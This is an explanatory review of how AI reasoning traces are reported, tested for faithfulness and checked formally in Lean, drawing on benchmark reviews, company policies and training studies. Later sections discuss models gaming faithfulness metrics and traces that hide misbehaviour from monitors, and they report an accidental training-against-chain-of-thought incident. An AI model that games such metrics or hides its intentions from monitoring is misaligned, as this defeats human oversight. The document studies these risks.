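Cornish and colleagues tested four models trained for autoformalisation and four general-purpose ones. All the specialised models often corrected errors silently. Goedel, which handled correct steps best among them, made silent corrections most often on the three harder sets of problems. The researchers think silent correction is a side effect of training models to produce statements that Lean can prove. The general-purpose models corrected errors much less often, and Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had fewer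 failures overall than Goedel on every set. They are also far larger, so the comparison doesn't show that specialised training alone accounts for the difference.

The test combines the three failures into one score, the share of all translations that show any of them. For example, if 100 pairs of steps produce 200 translations, in which 4 correct steps become false, 30 false steps become true and 10 translations are unusable, the score is (4 + 30 + 10) ÷ 200, or 22%. This gives error induction and silent correction the same weight, and Goedel had the best overall score of the specialised models despite its silent corrections. Silent correction is worse for checking a trace because it hides a mistake, whereas error induction raises a false alarm that someone can investigate.

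The score is a lower limit on unfaithful translation, because the test doesn't count a statement as a failure if the prover can't settle it, and it doesn't detect a translation that has the right truth value but a different meaning. Cornish and colleagues describe an extreme case, a system that writes 0 = 0 for every correct step and 0 = 1 for every false one, which would get a perfect score. The altered steps themselves seem sound, since three judge models considered 97.8% of them properly false, and human annotators agreed with one of those judges on 95.9% of a sample of 219.

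### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

Published AI reasoning rarely comes with formal proofs, but there is one large recent exception. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, reported in November that about 45% of the papers, or roughly 325, came with proof code that a computer can check. Willison (2026) describes a smaller release from August, when OpenAI published ten results with formalisations in Lean.

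A sceptical mathematician can check a paper with such code without following the whole argument, by running the checker and reading the formal statement and its definitions closely to make sure they express the intended theorem. Cornish and colleagues' results show that this reading is necessary if a model wrote the formal statement. The other 55% or so of papers need a conventional check of the argument. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error, the kind of mistake that a formal check of the same argument should catch.

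### Why a checked proof doesn't show how the model found it

Lean's kernel receives only a statement and a proof, so it has no information about the ideas the model tried first, the attempts that failed, or why it chose this argument. According to de Moura, users can also export a proof and check it with an independent program. This works because a proof's validity doesn't depend on where it came from, which is also why a successful check can't reveal its origin.

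The inequality from the beginning of this section has more than one proof. Someone could replace `lt_trans h2 h1` with `by linarith`, a command that automatically searches for a proof about linear inequalities. Lean accepts both proofs, regardless of how the model reached the conclusion. The `linarith` proof also doesn't show which inference steps the command found.

Developers also select and edit what they publish. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* describes its entries for First Proof, a set of mathematics research problems. For some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts. The model also exchanged drafts with ChatGPT for verification, formatting and style. Readers see neither the rejected attempts nor the changes. Willison notes that OpenAI said each of its ten August results cost under $2,000, but not how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. For the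 October release, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so fewer than one in ten led to a posted result.

People can also check a proof without fully understanding it. In 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of one of his theorems because he still had small doubts about the proof. De Moura recounts that a team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof in Lean with only minor corrections and simplified it, "without fully understanding the proof".

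None of this matters to someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true. But the failed attempts and the original chain of thought would be more informative than the finished proof for predicting whether the model will solve the next problem, or for finding out whether it borrowed a known argument. They would still need the same faithfulness tests as any other trace.

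## How often published work reports or tests traces

OpenAI's October release came with proof code for about 45% of its papers, but that was one release from one developer. Finding out what researchers usually do requires reading many papers and recording the same facts about each. Several reviews have done this for related questions, but their results are easy to misread because a paper can deal with reasoning traces in four different ways.

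### Four different counts

- **Showing a trace.** The model writes out its reasoning, but the score may still ignore it. In *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* (2025), three models wrote solutions to each problem, and a text search checked whether the correct answer appeared. A footnote acknowledges that a model could get credit for an answer it reached by chance or through faulty steps.
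- **Checking the steps.** In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025), trained students read the models' solutions and accepted the reasoning only if every step was correct. This is a verified solution rate with people as the verifiers. On short-answer questions, however, the reasoning score is simply the answer score.
- **Testing faithfulness.** The researchers look for evidence that the model relied on what it wrote, as Lanham and colleagues did when they cut chains short or added mistakes.
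- **Using formal notation.** The paper gives the reasoning as a formal trace, for instance in Lean.

A paper needs a trace to do any of the other three, but the four practices are otherwise largely independent. Lanham and colleagues tested faithfulness without grading every step for correctness, and checking a Lean proof does not test faithfulness. A figure for how often papers do one of these things therefore can't be used as the figure for another.

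### What 445 benchmarks score

The most detailed evidence on how researchers score language models comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of construct validity in benchmarks. It began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. The papers from three of the conferences date from 2018 to 2024, and those from the other three from 2020 to 2024. The researchers narrowed them down in three stages:

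1. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers.
2. GPT-4o mini read the titles and abstracts. It removed 1,251 papers that didn't introduce a benchmark, 92 that involved media other than text and images, and 324 that were mainly about something else. This left 522.
3. A team of 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept 445.

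The researchers tested the second stage by sorting 50 of the 2,189 papers by hand. GPT-4o mini had kept eight of the nine that belonged in the review. It may therefore have discarded about a ninth of the relevant papers, although nine papers are too few for a reliable estimate.

For each of the 445 papers, an expert filled in a questionnaire about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims based on it. For example, GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Its tasks are grade-school word problems, and its metric is exact matching, which compares the model's answer with a stored one. The most common metrics were:

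| Metric | Benchmarks that used it | Benchmarks that used only this |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 81.3% | 40.7% |
| Matching with partial credit | 20.9% | 0.9% |
| Language-model judge | 17.1% | 3.1% |
| Human ratings | 13.0% | 1.8% |

Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, readers can't easily tell whether a small gap between two models is due to chance.

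Bean and colleagues did not measure how many benchmarks ignore traces, because their questionnaire had no question about them. Benchmarks that use exact matching usually evaluate only the final answer, but exact matching can also be used to check an intermediate result, and a language-model judge may grade only the final answer. The 81.3% figure also covers all kinds of benchmarks, only 18.5% of which were about reasoning.

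Another answer in the questionnaire is weak evidence about the use of faithfulness tests. Only 32 benchmarks needed access to the model beyond its responses, such as the scores it gives each possible next token. Few benchmarks could therefore have used tests that measure changes in the probability of an answer, such as the better version of the filler-tokens metric. They could still have used tests that only compare answers.

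#### How far the experts agreed

Two experts independently coded a random sample of 46 papers. Across 30 questions, they agreed 68.1% of the time on average, with a mean kappa of 0.524. This is Brennan–Prediger kappa, which differs from Cohen's only in setting chance agreement at 1/k for a question with k options. On a yes/no question with 80% agreement, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

Experts could tick several options on the question about metrics, so Bean and colleagues measured how much their choices overlapped. If one expert ticks exact matching and the other ticks exact matching and human ratings, they share one of two options and the overlap is 50%. The average overlap was 55%. To calculate kappa, Bean and colleagues counted an overlap above 30% as agreement. Kappa was 0.512, which implies that the experts agreed on about 76% of the papers even under this lenient rule.

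The percentages for metrics are therefore approximate. The 40.7% figure is especially sensitive to disagreement, because a benchmark no longer counts toward it if an expert ticks a second metric.

The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it ends in 2024, before most of the research on reasoning models. Nwadike and colleagues argue that companies' own model reports show a similar pattern, often measuring reasoning only by the accuracy of answers. They cite reports from several developers but do not give a count.

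### What papers about reasoning study

Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, listed 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science and recorded which of them 1,598 papers on language models had considered. About 55% of the papers dealt with sequential organisation (putting steps in order) and 60% with breaking a problem into parts. Only 16% dealt with self-awareness, meaning a model's assessment of what it knows and can solve, and 8% with working backwards from a goal.

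The researchers conclude that the field concentrates on what is easy to quantify. However, their sample is not a cross-section of the field. They took the top ten results from each of a few general searches on the preprint server arXiv, then 100 papers from a search for each of the 28 elements by name. The search for self-awareness alone could have supplied about 6% of the sample. Self-awareness may well have a share below 16% in an ordinary sample of reasoning papers, so the imbalance could be larger than the one they measured.

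The coding is a bigger weakness. Two people and GPT-4.1 coded a subset of the papers, and GPT-4.1 then coded the whole set alone. The agreement on the subset was 0.593 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The statistic is an intraclass correlation of a type that describes the average of all three coders. The usual conversion to a single coder, r, gives:

r = 0.593 ÷ (3 − 2 × 0.593) ≈ 0.33

GPT-4.1 may have done better than this on the full set, because the researchers improved its instructions after feedback from the human coders. Either way, the gap between 55% and 16% is more trustworthy than a gap of a few points would be.

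These shares don't measure how often papers report or test traces. A paper can study sequential organisation without printing a trace. The list also includes "verification", but this means a model checking its own steps, not researchers checking them.

In the main part of their study, Kargupta and colleagues labelled about 192,000 traces for the same 28 elements. Logical coherence appeared in 91% of the traces but was only weakly associated with success. These results are evidence about what models write, and the researchers accept that very different underlying processes can produce the same visible behaviour.

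#### Claims about chains of thought

Barez and colleagues sampled work on traces more directly. They took the 1,000 most recent papers whose abstracts mentioned chain of thought, dating from April 2024 to June 2025, and sorted them into five levels by how strongly they claimed that chain of thought made a system interpretable. The 217 papers that relied on chain of thought for interpretability or safety were those in the two highest levels, with 186 in one and 31 in the other.

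Those 217 papers have the most reason to test faithfulness. But the analysis counted their claims, not their tests, so it can't show how many of the papers had evidence for their claims.

#### Research on people using AI

*Reasoning About Reasoning* (Mothilal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 258 papers on language models published between 2020 and 2025 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Of these, 162 (63%) explicitly mentioned the models' reasoning. Among the papers that applied a model to a task, 47 (26%) used a form of chain of thought.

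The 26% is the closest figure to a count of papers that show a trace, but a system can use a chain of thought without showing it to anyone. In one of the papers, an assistant robot's language models reason step by step about what the user wants, and the user sees the result as map annotations and path indicators on the robot's screen.

These papers mostly judged reasoning by how useful people found it. One study of coaching agents, for example, measured users' satisfaction and enjoyment. Mothilal and colleagues criticise the field for putting too much weight on plausibility and ignoring faithfulness. Their criticism seems fair, but it is a general assessment of one conference, and they don't report how many papers tested either property. Two of the researchers coded the papers and measured their agreement on 30 chosen at random.

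### Untested explanations before and beyond chains of thought

Researchers were presenting explanations without testing them before chains of thought became common. Mainali and Weber (2023), in *What's meant by explainable model*, reviewed 187 papers from 2016 to 2022 that applied AI to a practical problem and described their model as explainable or interpretable. The search was limited to papers that mentioned SHAP or LIME, two popular methods for estimating how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. In 152 of the papers (81%), the researchers had not evaluated the explanations at all. (The similarity to the 81.3% for exact matching is a coincidence.)

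Any experiment on the quality of the explanations counted as an evaluation, even a case study. Researchers who introduced their own method evaluated it in 16 of 49 papers (33%), while those who used existing methods evaluated them in 19 of 138 (14%).

Few of the evaluations clearly concerned faithfulness. Mainali and Weber say that, of the 16 papers with new methods, five measured stability and faithfulness and four measured fidelity, such as how often a simplified model makes the same prediction as the original. Their review covers only open-access papers in English, and only one person read the full texts, so there is no measure of agreement between coders.

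#### Cancer imaging

A later review, *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, 2026), addresses a similar question for AI systems that read medical scans. It covers 371 studies published from 2017 to 2024. Most of their explanations were heatmaps laid over a scan or scores for individual features. Only seven studies relied mainly on written explanations added after a prediction, so the results concern AI explanations in general more than reasoning traces.

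Of the 371 studies, 193 (52%) reported some validation of their explanations:

| Type of validation | Studies |
|---|---|
| Judgement by experts or users | 104 |
| Mixed methods | 74 |
| Quantitative metrics | 10 |
| Comparison with clinical or biological knowledge | 8 |

The numbers add up to 196 because the categories overlap. The ten studies with quantitative metrics are 5.2% of those that reported validation and 2.7% of all 371. Many of the mixed-methods studies also used a quantitative measure, combined with expert opinion.

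However, Fotopoulos found that most of the metrics assessed the quality of the model's predictions rather than its explanations. The experts usually judged whether an explanation looked reasonable, which is a test of plausibility. The share of studies that tested faithfulness must therefore be well below 52%, but the review doesn't allow a precise estimate.

Three reviewers divided the full texts, and a fourth checked ten studies from each batch. They settled disagreements by discussion. The search covered only English-language papers in two databases, so it may have missed work in computer science journals.

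The two reviews' figures, 19% and 52%, are not comparable enough to show that evaluation increased. Mainali and Weber looked at many kinds of application but only at papers that mentioned two particular methods, while the later review covered one branch of medicine and a wider range of methods. The periods they covered also overlap.

#### Language models in medicine

In *Critique of impure reason*, a review in the journal *eLife*, Sim and Chen (2025) divide evaluations of medical language models into four types. Conclusion-based evaluation scores the final answer. Rationale-based evaluation examines the written reasoning. Mechanistic evaluation looks for the inputs or internal signals that drove an answer, and interactive evaluation challenges the model in a dialogue or game. They call rationale-based evaluations "relatively scarce".

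Sim and Chen's table of 20 medical reasoning methods includes examples of traces that researchers show but do not check. For HuatuoGPT-o1 and MedVLM-R1, they list the written reasoning as an advantage because it makes the models more interpretable, but they list the evaluations as a disadvantage because they covered only accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions. For MedFound, by contrast, clinicians scored the reasoning itself with a rubric.

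Reading the traces can reveal problems that answer scores don't show. Clinicians who studied DeepSeek-R1 on questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam found cases where the reasoning supported one option and the model chose another. Such reviews take a lot of experts' time, and some researchers now use a second language model to judge the traces.

"Relatively scarce" is an expert judgement, not a measured share. The 20 methods are a selection of notable work, so the proportion whose reasoning was properly checked would not be a sound estimate for medical AI as a whole.

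### Formal traces remain uncounted

None of these reviews counted papers that give reasoning in formal notation, though some of their categories look similar. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks asked for structured responses, such as JSON, a standard format for labelled data. JSON's rules let a program check whether a file is correctly formatted, but not whether one statement in it follows from another. Another 5.7% of the benchmarks measured code generation, where the program is normally the answer and not a record of how the model reached it.

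The other percentages don't show what share of benchmarks have formal traces either. For example, 18.7% of the benchmarks did not use exact matching, but the share with formal traces could be higher, because a benchmark can match the final answer exactly and also run the steps through a proof checker. Formal traces are probably much less common in fields such as medicine than in mathematics, because the rules for each step are harder to state, but these reviews don't show how large the difference is.

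A direct count would also need a rule for borderline cases, such as benchmarks that require a Lean proof. The proof is both the model's answer and a series of steps that a program can check. Including these benchmarks would raise the total considerably in mathematics but hardly at all in other fields.

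## Why benchmarks score answers and formal traces stay rare

The reviews of published work recorded what researchers did but not why. Most proposed explanations start from a documented fact, such as the ease of scoring an answer or the secrecy of the leading companies. But the claim that this fact keeps traces out of published results is usually an inference.

### Answers are cheap to score and easy to compare

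A program can score an answer by comparing it with a stored one, and anyone who has the benchmark can repeat the comparison. Kearns (2025) writes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that public datasets make results reproducible, and that clear metrics show policymakers how well models perform and researchers what remains unsolved. Under the Common Task Framework, researchers build a system with one part of a dataset and test its predictions on another. AI researchers have followed this convention since DARPA, the American military's research agency, adopted it in the late 1980s, so they were scoring answers long before chains of thought became common.

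Answer scores are less comparable than they look. Kearns notes that a model may have seen the test questions in training, that annotators make mistakes in answer keys, and that changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift results drastically. Step labels have the further disadvantage that each applies to a single trace, whereas researchers can write an answer key once and use it for every model. For a benchmark of 500 problems, the key needs 500 entries. If researchers compare ten models whose traces average eight steps, grading the traces by hand takes 500 × 10 × 8 = 40,000 judgements, and each new model adds 4,000.

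*RFEval*, a benchmark that inserts flawed arguments into a model's reasoning, gives some idea of the labour involved. Eight graduate students reviewed a sample of the arguments, with two people on each item. They agreed on 85.5% of their yes/no decisions, or 0.71 after correcting for the 50% agreement expected by chance. Eight graduate students also made 1,035 judgements to check the language model that did the scoring. These figures show that checking reasoning takes trained people, but they count decisions rather than hours or wages, so any estimate of how much more it costs than checking answers is an inference.

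Cost is a weaker explanation for the shortage of faithfulness tests, because some tests need no human labels. Basu and Chakraborty put the cost of their sentence-removal test at $1 to $2 per model and task. The test uses 2n + 3 queries for a trace with n steps, so a typical six-step trace needs 15.

Tests that are easy to run still need checking. In one of Basu and Chakraborty's tasks, which asked for the topic of a news story, the program that extracted the answers initially picked up category words that the model had mentioned in passing. After they corrected the program, Claude's measured accuracy rose from 27% to 86%, and the share of steps that seemed necessary fell from 73% to 3.5%.

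### No agreed definition and no answer key

*RFEval* states that no consensus definition of faithfulness exists and adopts its own. Researchers can score accuracy against stored answers, but to report faithfulness they have to choose a definition, defend it and explain why other metrics may disagree.

Although the lack of a definition of faithfulness is well documented, its effect on publishing is not. It may discourage benchmark developers, who want a number that others will accept. It has had nearly the opposite effect on specialists, since many groups have published their own metrics. The lack of a definition is therefore a better explanation for the absence of a standard faithfulness score than for an absence of tests.

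### Most subjects have no formal language for reasoning

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as the areas where a program can check correctness. In most of these, the program checks only the outcome. Unit tests run code on sample inputs, a database lookup confirms a fact, and a game ends in a win or a loss. Only proof checkers, used in mathematics and logic, examine each inference.

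Law is an example of why the list is short. Someone could write "the driver took reasonable care" as a symbol in a formal language, and a program could check what follows from it. But the two sides usually dispute whether the driver took reasonable care, and no program can decide that from the rules of logic. A formal trace would have to assume an answer to this hard question and would check only the easier steps that follow from it.

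The connection to rare formal traces is an inference, but a strong one, since nobody can publish a formal trace in a subject that has no suitable notation. The lack of notation doesn't explain the gaps within mathematics, where Lean is available but more than half of OpenAI's October manuscripts came without proof code. Part of the reason may be that automatic translation into Lean makes mistakes. Another is that developers don't think their models need Lean. When Quanta Magazine asked Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI whether Lean had helped with the unit distance proof, he replied that the model reasons as a person would, and "when humans reason, we don't use Lean".

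### The leading companies withhold raw traces

OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* states that the company does not expose raw reasoning tokens. Developers can request a summary, see how many reasoning tokens the model used, and receive an encrypted copy of the reasoning to send back with later requests.

OpenAI explained the policy when it introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the chain of thought. A trace is more useful for monitoring if the company has not trained the model to keep its reasoning presentable, but such a trace may contain text that the company doesn't want users to see. OpenAI acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

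OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models are an exception. Their raw traces are available for analysis and safety research, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers not to show them to end users, because they may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's private instructions.

Anthropic has shown users less of its models' reasoning over time. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes the policy in 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning. Users of the Claude 4 models got a summary written by a different model and had to contact the sales team for the full text. Anthropic now tells developers that what they see is "never the raw chain of thought". Since Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even the summary is off by default, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

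Anthropic's main stated concern is distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's output. It gives this as its reason for blocking certain edits to conversations that contain hidden reasoning, though it accepts that some of those edits have legitimate uses. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Some of the prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which would produce training data.

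Google has a similar policy. According to its *Gemini thinking*, users see summaries of the model's raw thoughts. Google always returns an encrypted record of the reasoning, but the summary is optional and may be empty. Google may have the same commercial motives as OpenAI and Anthropic, but this is an inference from what those two companies have said.

#### What outsiders can test on a summary

| Test | With the raw trace | With only a summary |
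|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | Look for the hint in the trace | A mention is informative, but an omission may come from the summariser |
| Altered step | Edit the step and let the model continue | Impossible for the hidden steps |
| Prediction | Test whether the trace helps predict other answers | Possible, but it tests the summary |
| Step checking | Check every written step | Only the steps that the summary includes |

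Summaries can contain very little detail. In *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked for a detailed summary of a model's work on a puzzle about weighing 12 coins. The summary had five sections, with headings such as "Analyzing second weighing outcomes for 12-coin puzzle". Such a heading identifies what the model was working on but contains no step that anyone could check.

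Technical restrictions rule out other experiments. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that developers can't turn thinking off, so they can't cleanly compare accuracy with and without it. They also can't write the beginning of the model's answer. If they change an earlier message and send back the hidden reasoning that followed it, the request fails or the model continues without that reasoning. Developers therefore can't run the mediation analysis that Zaman and Srivastava used on hints, which pairs one version of a question with the trace from the other.

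*RFEval* ran into the same problem with closed models. As a workaround, it supplied the altered reasoning in a separate message, but the models often treated that text as the user's. The results were therefore weak evidence of how the models use their own reasoning.

Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains how developers can see the number of hidden reasoning tokens. In its example, these made up 312 of the 348 output tokens. Outsiders can use such counts to study how much reasoning a model writes on different problems, but not its content. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) argues that showing only a summary is more than a technical choice, because it affects whether external auditors can evaluate a released model.

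Secrecy explains why outsiders rarely test the leading commercial models' traces, but not why benchmarks in general score answers. The 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed date from 2018 to 2024, and OpenAI began hiding its reasoning models' traces only in 2024. Researchers can also use open-weight models, as they did in most of the experiments on altered steps. The companies themselves have the raw traces, so secrecy doesn't stop them from running the tests and publishing the results.

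### How training on correct answers affects traces

Many reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the quantity that training tries to minimise:

loss = −E[verify(y, y\*)] + β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is the model's whole output, including its trace, and y\* is the correct answer. The verifier returns 1 if the answer in y is correct and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over questions and outputs. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model, π, and an earlier version, π_ref. This term discourages large changes, and β sets its weight.

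The trace is part of the output y, but the verifier does not score it. When an answer is correct, training makes the whole output more likely, including any steps that did not contribute to the answer. DeepSeek-R1 had a second reward for following the required format, but *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) notes that neither reward evaluated the reasoning.

That paper presents this as an advantage, since the model can explore whatever reasoning makes it more accurate, and models trained this way began to check their own work. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that reinforcement learning might encourage faithful traces, but that the chances were "not very high".

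#### The fall of 10 to 14 points

The most specific evidence for Izmailov's doubt is the result that Basu and Chakraborty cite from Han and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. It comes from *RFEval*, which tests a model as follows:

1. The model answers a question, and a judge records which answer its reasoning, explanation and final answer each support.
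2. The researchers start the model's reasoning with a flawed argument for a different answer and let it continue.
3. The output counts as faithful if the parts agree with each other in both runs, and if the flawed argument changed the answer that the model's reasoning or final answer supports.

A model that changes its position partway through counts as consistent only if it identifies what was wrong with the earlier reasoning. The benchmark leaves out items where the flawed argument supports the model's original position.

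The researchers compared versions of two 7-billion-parameter models at different stages of training. Supervised fine-tuning means training a model to imitate written examples.

| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.33% | 65.87% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 60.05% | 61.38% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.74% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 46.32% | 50.93% |

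Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered the score from 60.05 to 46.32 for MiMo, a drop of 13.73 points, and from 61.38 to 50.93 for Olmo, a drop of 10.45 points. The published range is correct, but it covers only two small models and one order of training. With reinforcement learning alone, MiMo scored within a point of its base model, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning always makes traces less faithful.

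Like the intervention faithfulness rate, this score penalises a model that points out a planted mistake and returns to its original answer. Reinforcement learning may make models better at rejecting bad arguments, which would lower their scores.

Across the 12 models in the main experiment, most failures instead occurred because parts of the output contradicted each other. Many were silent corrections, in which the model dropped the flawed argument without saying so. These are faults in the trace, but they show that the model wasn't misled by the mistake. The fully trained MiMo scored 85.75% on legal questions but only 7.12% on mathematics, where a model is more likely to recognise a planted error.

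#### Whether the answer depends on the trace

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured two properties before and after training. The first is the causal importance of reasoning, or CIR, which applies the idea of early answering to every token. It compares the probability of the model's answer after token k, pₖ, with its probability after the full trace of T tokens, p_T:

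CIR = (1 ÷ T) × Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and, with base-2 logarithms, at most 1. Suppose a trace has four tokens, and the answer has a probability of 0.1 after each of the first two and 0.9 after each of the last two. The divergences are 0.53, 0.53, 0 and 0, so the CIR is about 0.27. If the probability had been 0.9 from the first token, the CIR would be 0.

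The second property is the sufficiency of reasoning, or SR. Another model reads the trace with the stated answer removed and tries to answer the question twice, once with the question shown and once without it. SR is the share of traces for which the two answers match. Yu and colleagues call this a permissive test because a trace can pass even if steps are missing.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks, with rewards only for correct answers. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On tasks where both scores ended up low, a model trained to answer directly did about as well as one trained to reason first. The model evidently didn't need the trace for those tasks, and the training didn't reward using it.

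Rewarding correct answers doesn't guarantee faithful traces, but it doesn't always make them less faithful. Yu and colleagues found that a small amount of supervised training on good traces raised both scores, which kept rising during the reinforcement learning that followed. In *RFEval*, scores fell after the same sequence. The two results are compatible because CIR rises when an answer depends more on the text, while *RFEval* also requires a consistent response to a planted mistake. Basu and Chakraborty found the highest step necessity in models they believed had been trained with reinforcement learning. In Chen and colleagues' study, such training modestly raised the rate at which models acknowledged hints.

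This kind of training may also encourage developers to report only answers, because they already have a program that checks them, though this link is an inference.

### The case for scoring only the answer

Someone who wants a correct proof or a working program can check the result directly, and that check is more reliable than any evidence from the trace. If Lean accepts a proof of the right statement, the theorem is true even if the model's chain of thought was nonsense. A mathematician would find a wrong proof with a faithful trace much less useful.

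There are also useful systems that offer no reasoning. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, gave Quanta Magazine the example of AlphaFold, Google's tool for predicting protein structures. It relies on very complex statistical associations that nobody has identified, but its predictions seem to work. Biologists can compare a predicted structure with a measured one, so they don't need an explanation of how AlphaFold produced it.

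Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI is trying to build models that solve important problems and speed up research, and that he finds it "more interesting and more productive" to discuss what they can do than to qualify each success with how they did it. The design of some of the best systems supports his view. Mitchell and Kambhampati both point out that ordinary software often guides a model and verifies its output. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for example, relies on Lean. The checker makes such a system reliable whether or not the trace is faithful.

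Valuing readable traces too highly could slow progress. Pradeep Dasigi, who helped train open reasoning models at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, worries that researchers may not be exploring other ways to make models accurate. Scoring models by their answers treats all methods equally, including those that produce no readable text.

This argument depends on how good the check is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* concedes that a program can pass weak unit tests without being correct. Stronger tests would catch more of these programs, so the problem is a reason to improve the tests rather than to read the trace.

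#### Mitchell's reply

Mitchell accepts that reasoning models work, and says that whether their traces matter depends on the use. But she wants "the right answer for the right reason" so that people can trust the answer, including in subjects where nobody can easily check it. In her research, reasoning models did very well on a carefully designed set of visual puzzles, partly by using superficial shortcuts. Their high scores therefore give little assurance that they would solve new puzzles on which those shortcuts fail.

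Medical advice is harder to check than a mathematical answer. A doctor who follows a model's recommendation sees what happens to the patient, but not what would have happened with another treatment. The result may take years to appear, and a good decision can still end badly. The doctor has to judge the reasons before acting, and could be misled by a trace that doesn't match the model's real reasons.

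Bubeck's argument is convincing for results that someone can check independently, one at a time. Mitchell's is stronger when people have to rely on a model before they can check it, or use its past successes to predict how it will do on different problems. Even then, her argument doesn't show that publishing a trace would help. An untested trace can make a bad recommendation more persuasive, so her argument supports testing the model's reasoning, whether through its trace, its internal activations or its behaviour on altered questions.

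*RFEval* adds some evidence that answer scores can't replace such tests. It reports a correlation of 0.09 between accuracy and its faithfulness score (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31), after adjusting for differences between models and tasks.

### A published score could become a training target

If customers or regulators compared models by a faithfulness score, developers would have a reason to train models to raise it. A model might then learn to score well without describing its reasoning any more accurately. This would be an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

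Researchers already use such scores in training. Yu and colleagues added rewards for CIR and SR to the reward for correct answers, and both scores rose while accuracy stayed about the same. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) penalises unsupported steps and credits valid partial solutions. It reports fewer invented facts with no loss of accuracy, although its reward is closer to validity than to faithfulness. Basu and Chakraborty propose rewarding a model when deleting a step changes its answer. They tried this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 200 mathematics problems, and say they still need to measure step necessity after training.

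These methods may improve traces, but a higher score on the metric used in training is weak evidence that they do. A model could raise its CIR by delaying its answer until the last few tokens of the trace, even if the earlier text did not affect the answer. It could raise its SR by rewording the answer, since the test removes only exact matches. For 36 + 59, a trace that ended with "one less than 96" would still reveal the answer. Rewarding necessary steps could train a model to stop repeating key results or correcting its own mistakes, because both make its answer less sensitive to deletions.

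The danger is greater for monitorability, because a model trained to write acceptable traces may learn to leave out signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. That advantage could disappear if training rewarded traces for looking harmless.

Something like this has already happened by accident. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes, the signal used to judge the model's behaviour was exposed to its chain of thought. It was at least the second such incident at Anthropic. Redwood Research says the mistake significantly reduces its confidence that the model's traces would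 reveal an intention to misbehave. The accident shows how easily training can put pressure on a trace even when the developer means to protect it, although no faithfulness score was involved.

Researchers are documented to train on these metrics, but it is only a conjecture that developers withhold faithfulness scores to avoid creating a target. Withholding them would give limited protection, because a developer can train on any published metric without reporting its score.

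## Proposals for a common reporting standard

Papers on AI reasoning often give readers too little information to compare their results. Two papers can both report a "reasoning" score even though one compared answers with a key and the other checked every step. Several groups have proposed remedies, but most address the quality of the written steps, and few address whether the model relied on them.

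### Levels of evidence

Nwadike and colleagues sort claims about reasoning into three levels, according to what the researchers tested:

- **Level 0, outcome only.** The paper reports how many answers were correct. It should also state the conditions, such as the prompt format, the token limit, the tools available and the number of attempts at each question.
- **Level 1, trace present.** The paper also provides traces but doesn't test them. Readers can learn how long the traces are or how many tools the model called, but not whether the steps are correct.
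- **Level 2, trace verified.** A program or judge checks the steps, and the paper reports the step validity rate and the verified solution rate.

Level 2 adds two recommended tests where feasible, the intervention faithfulness rate and a measure of how well the model decides when to stop.

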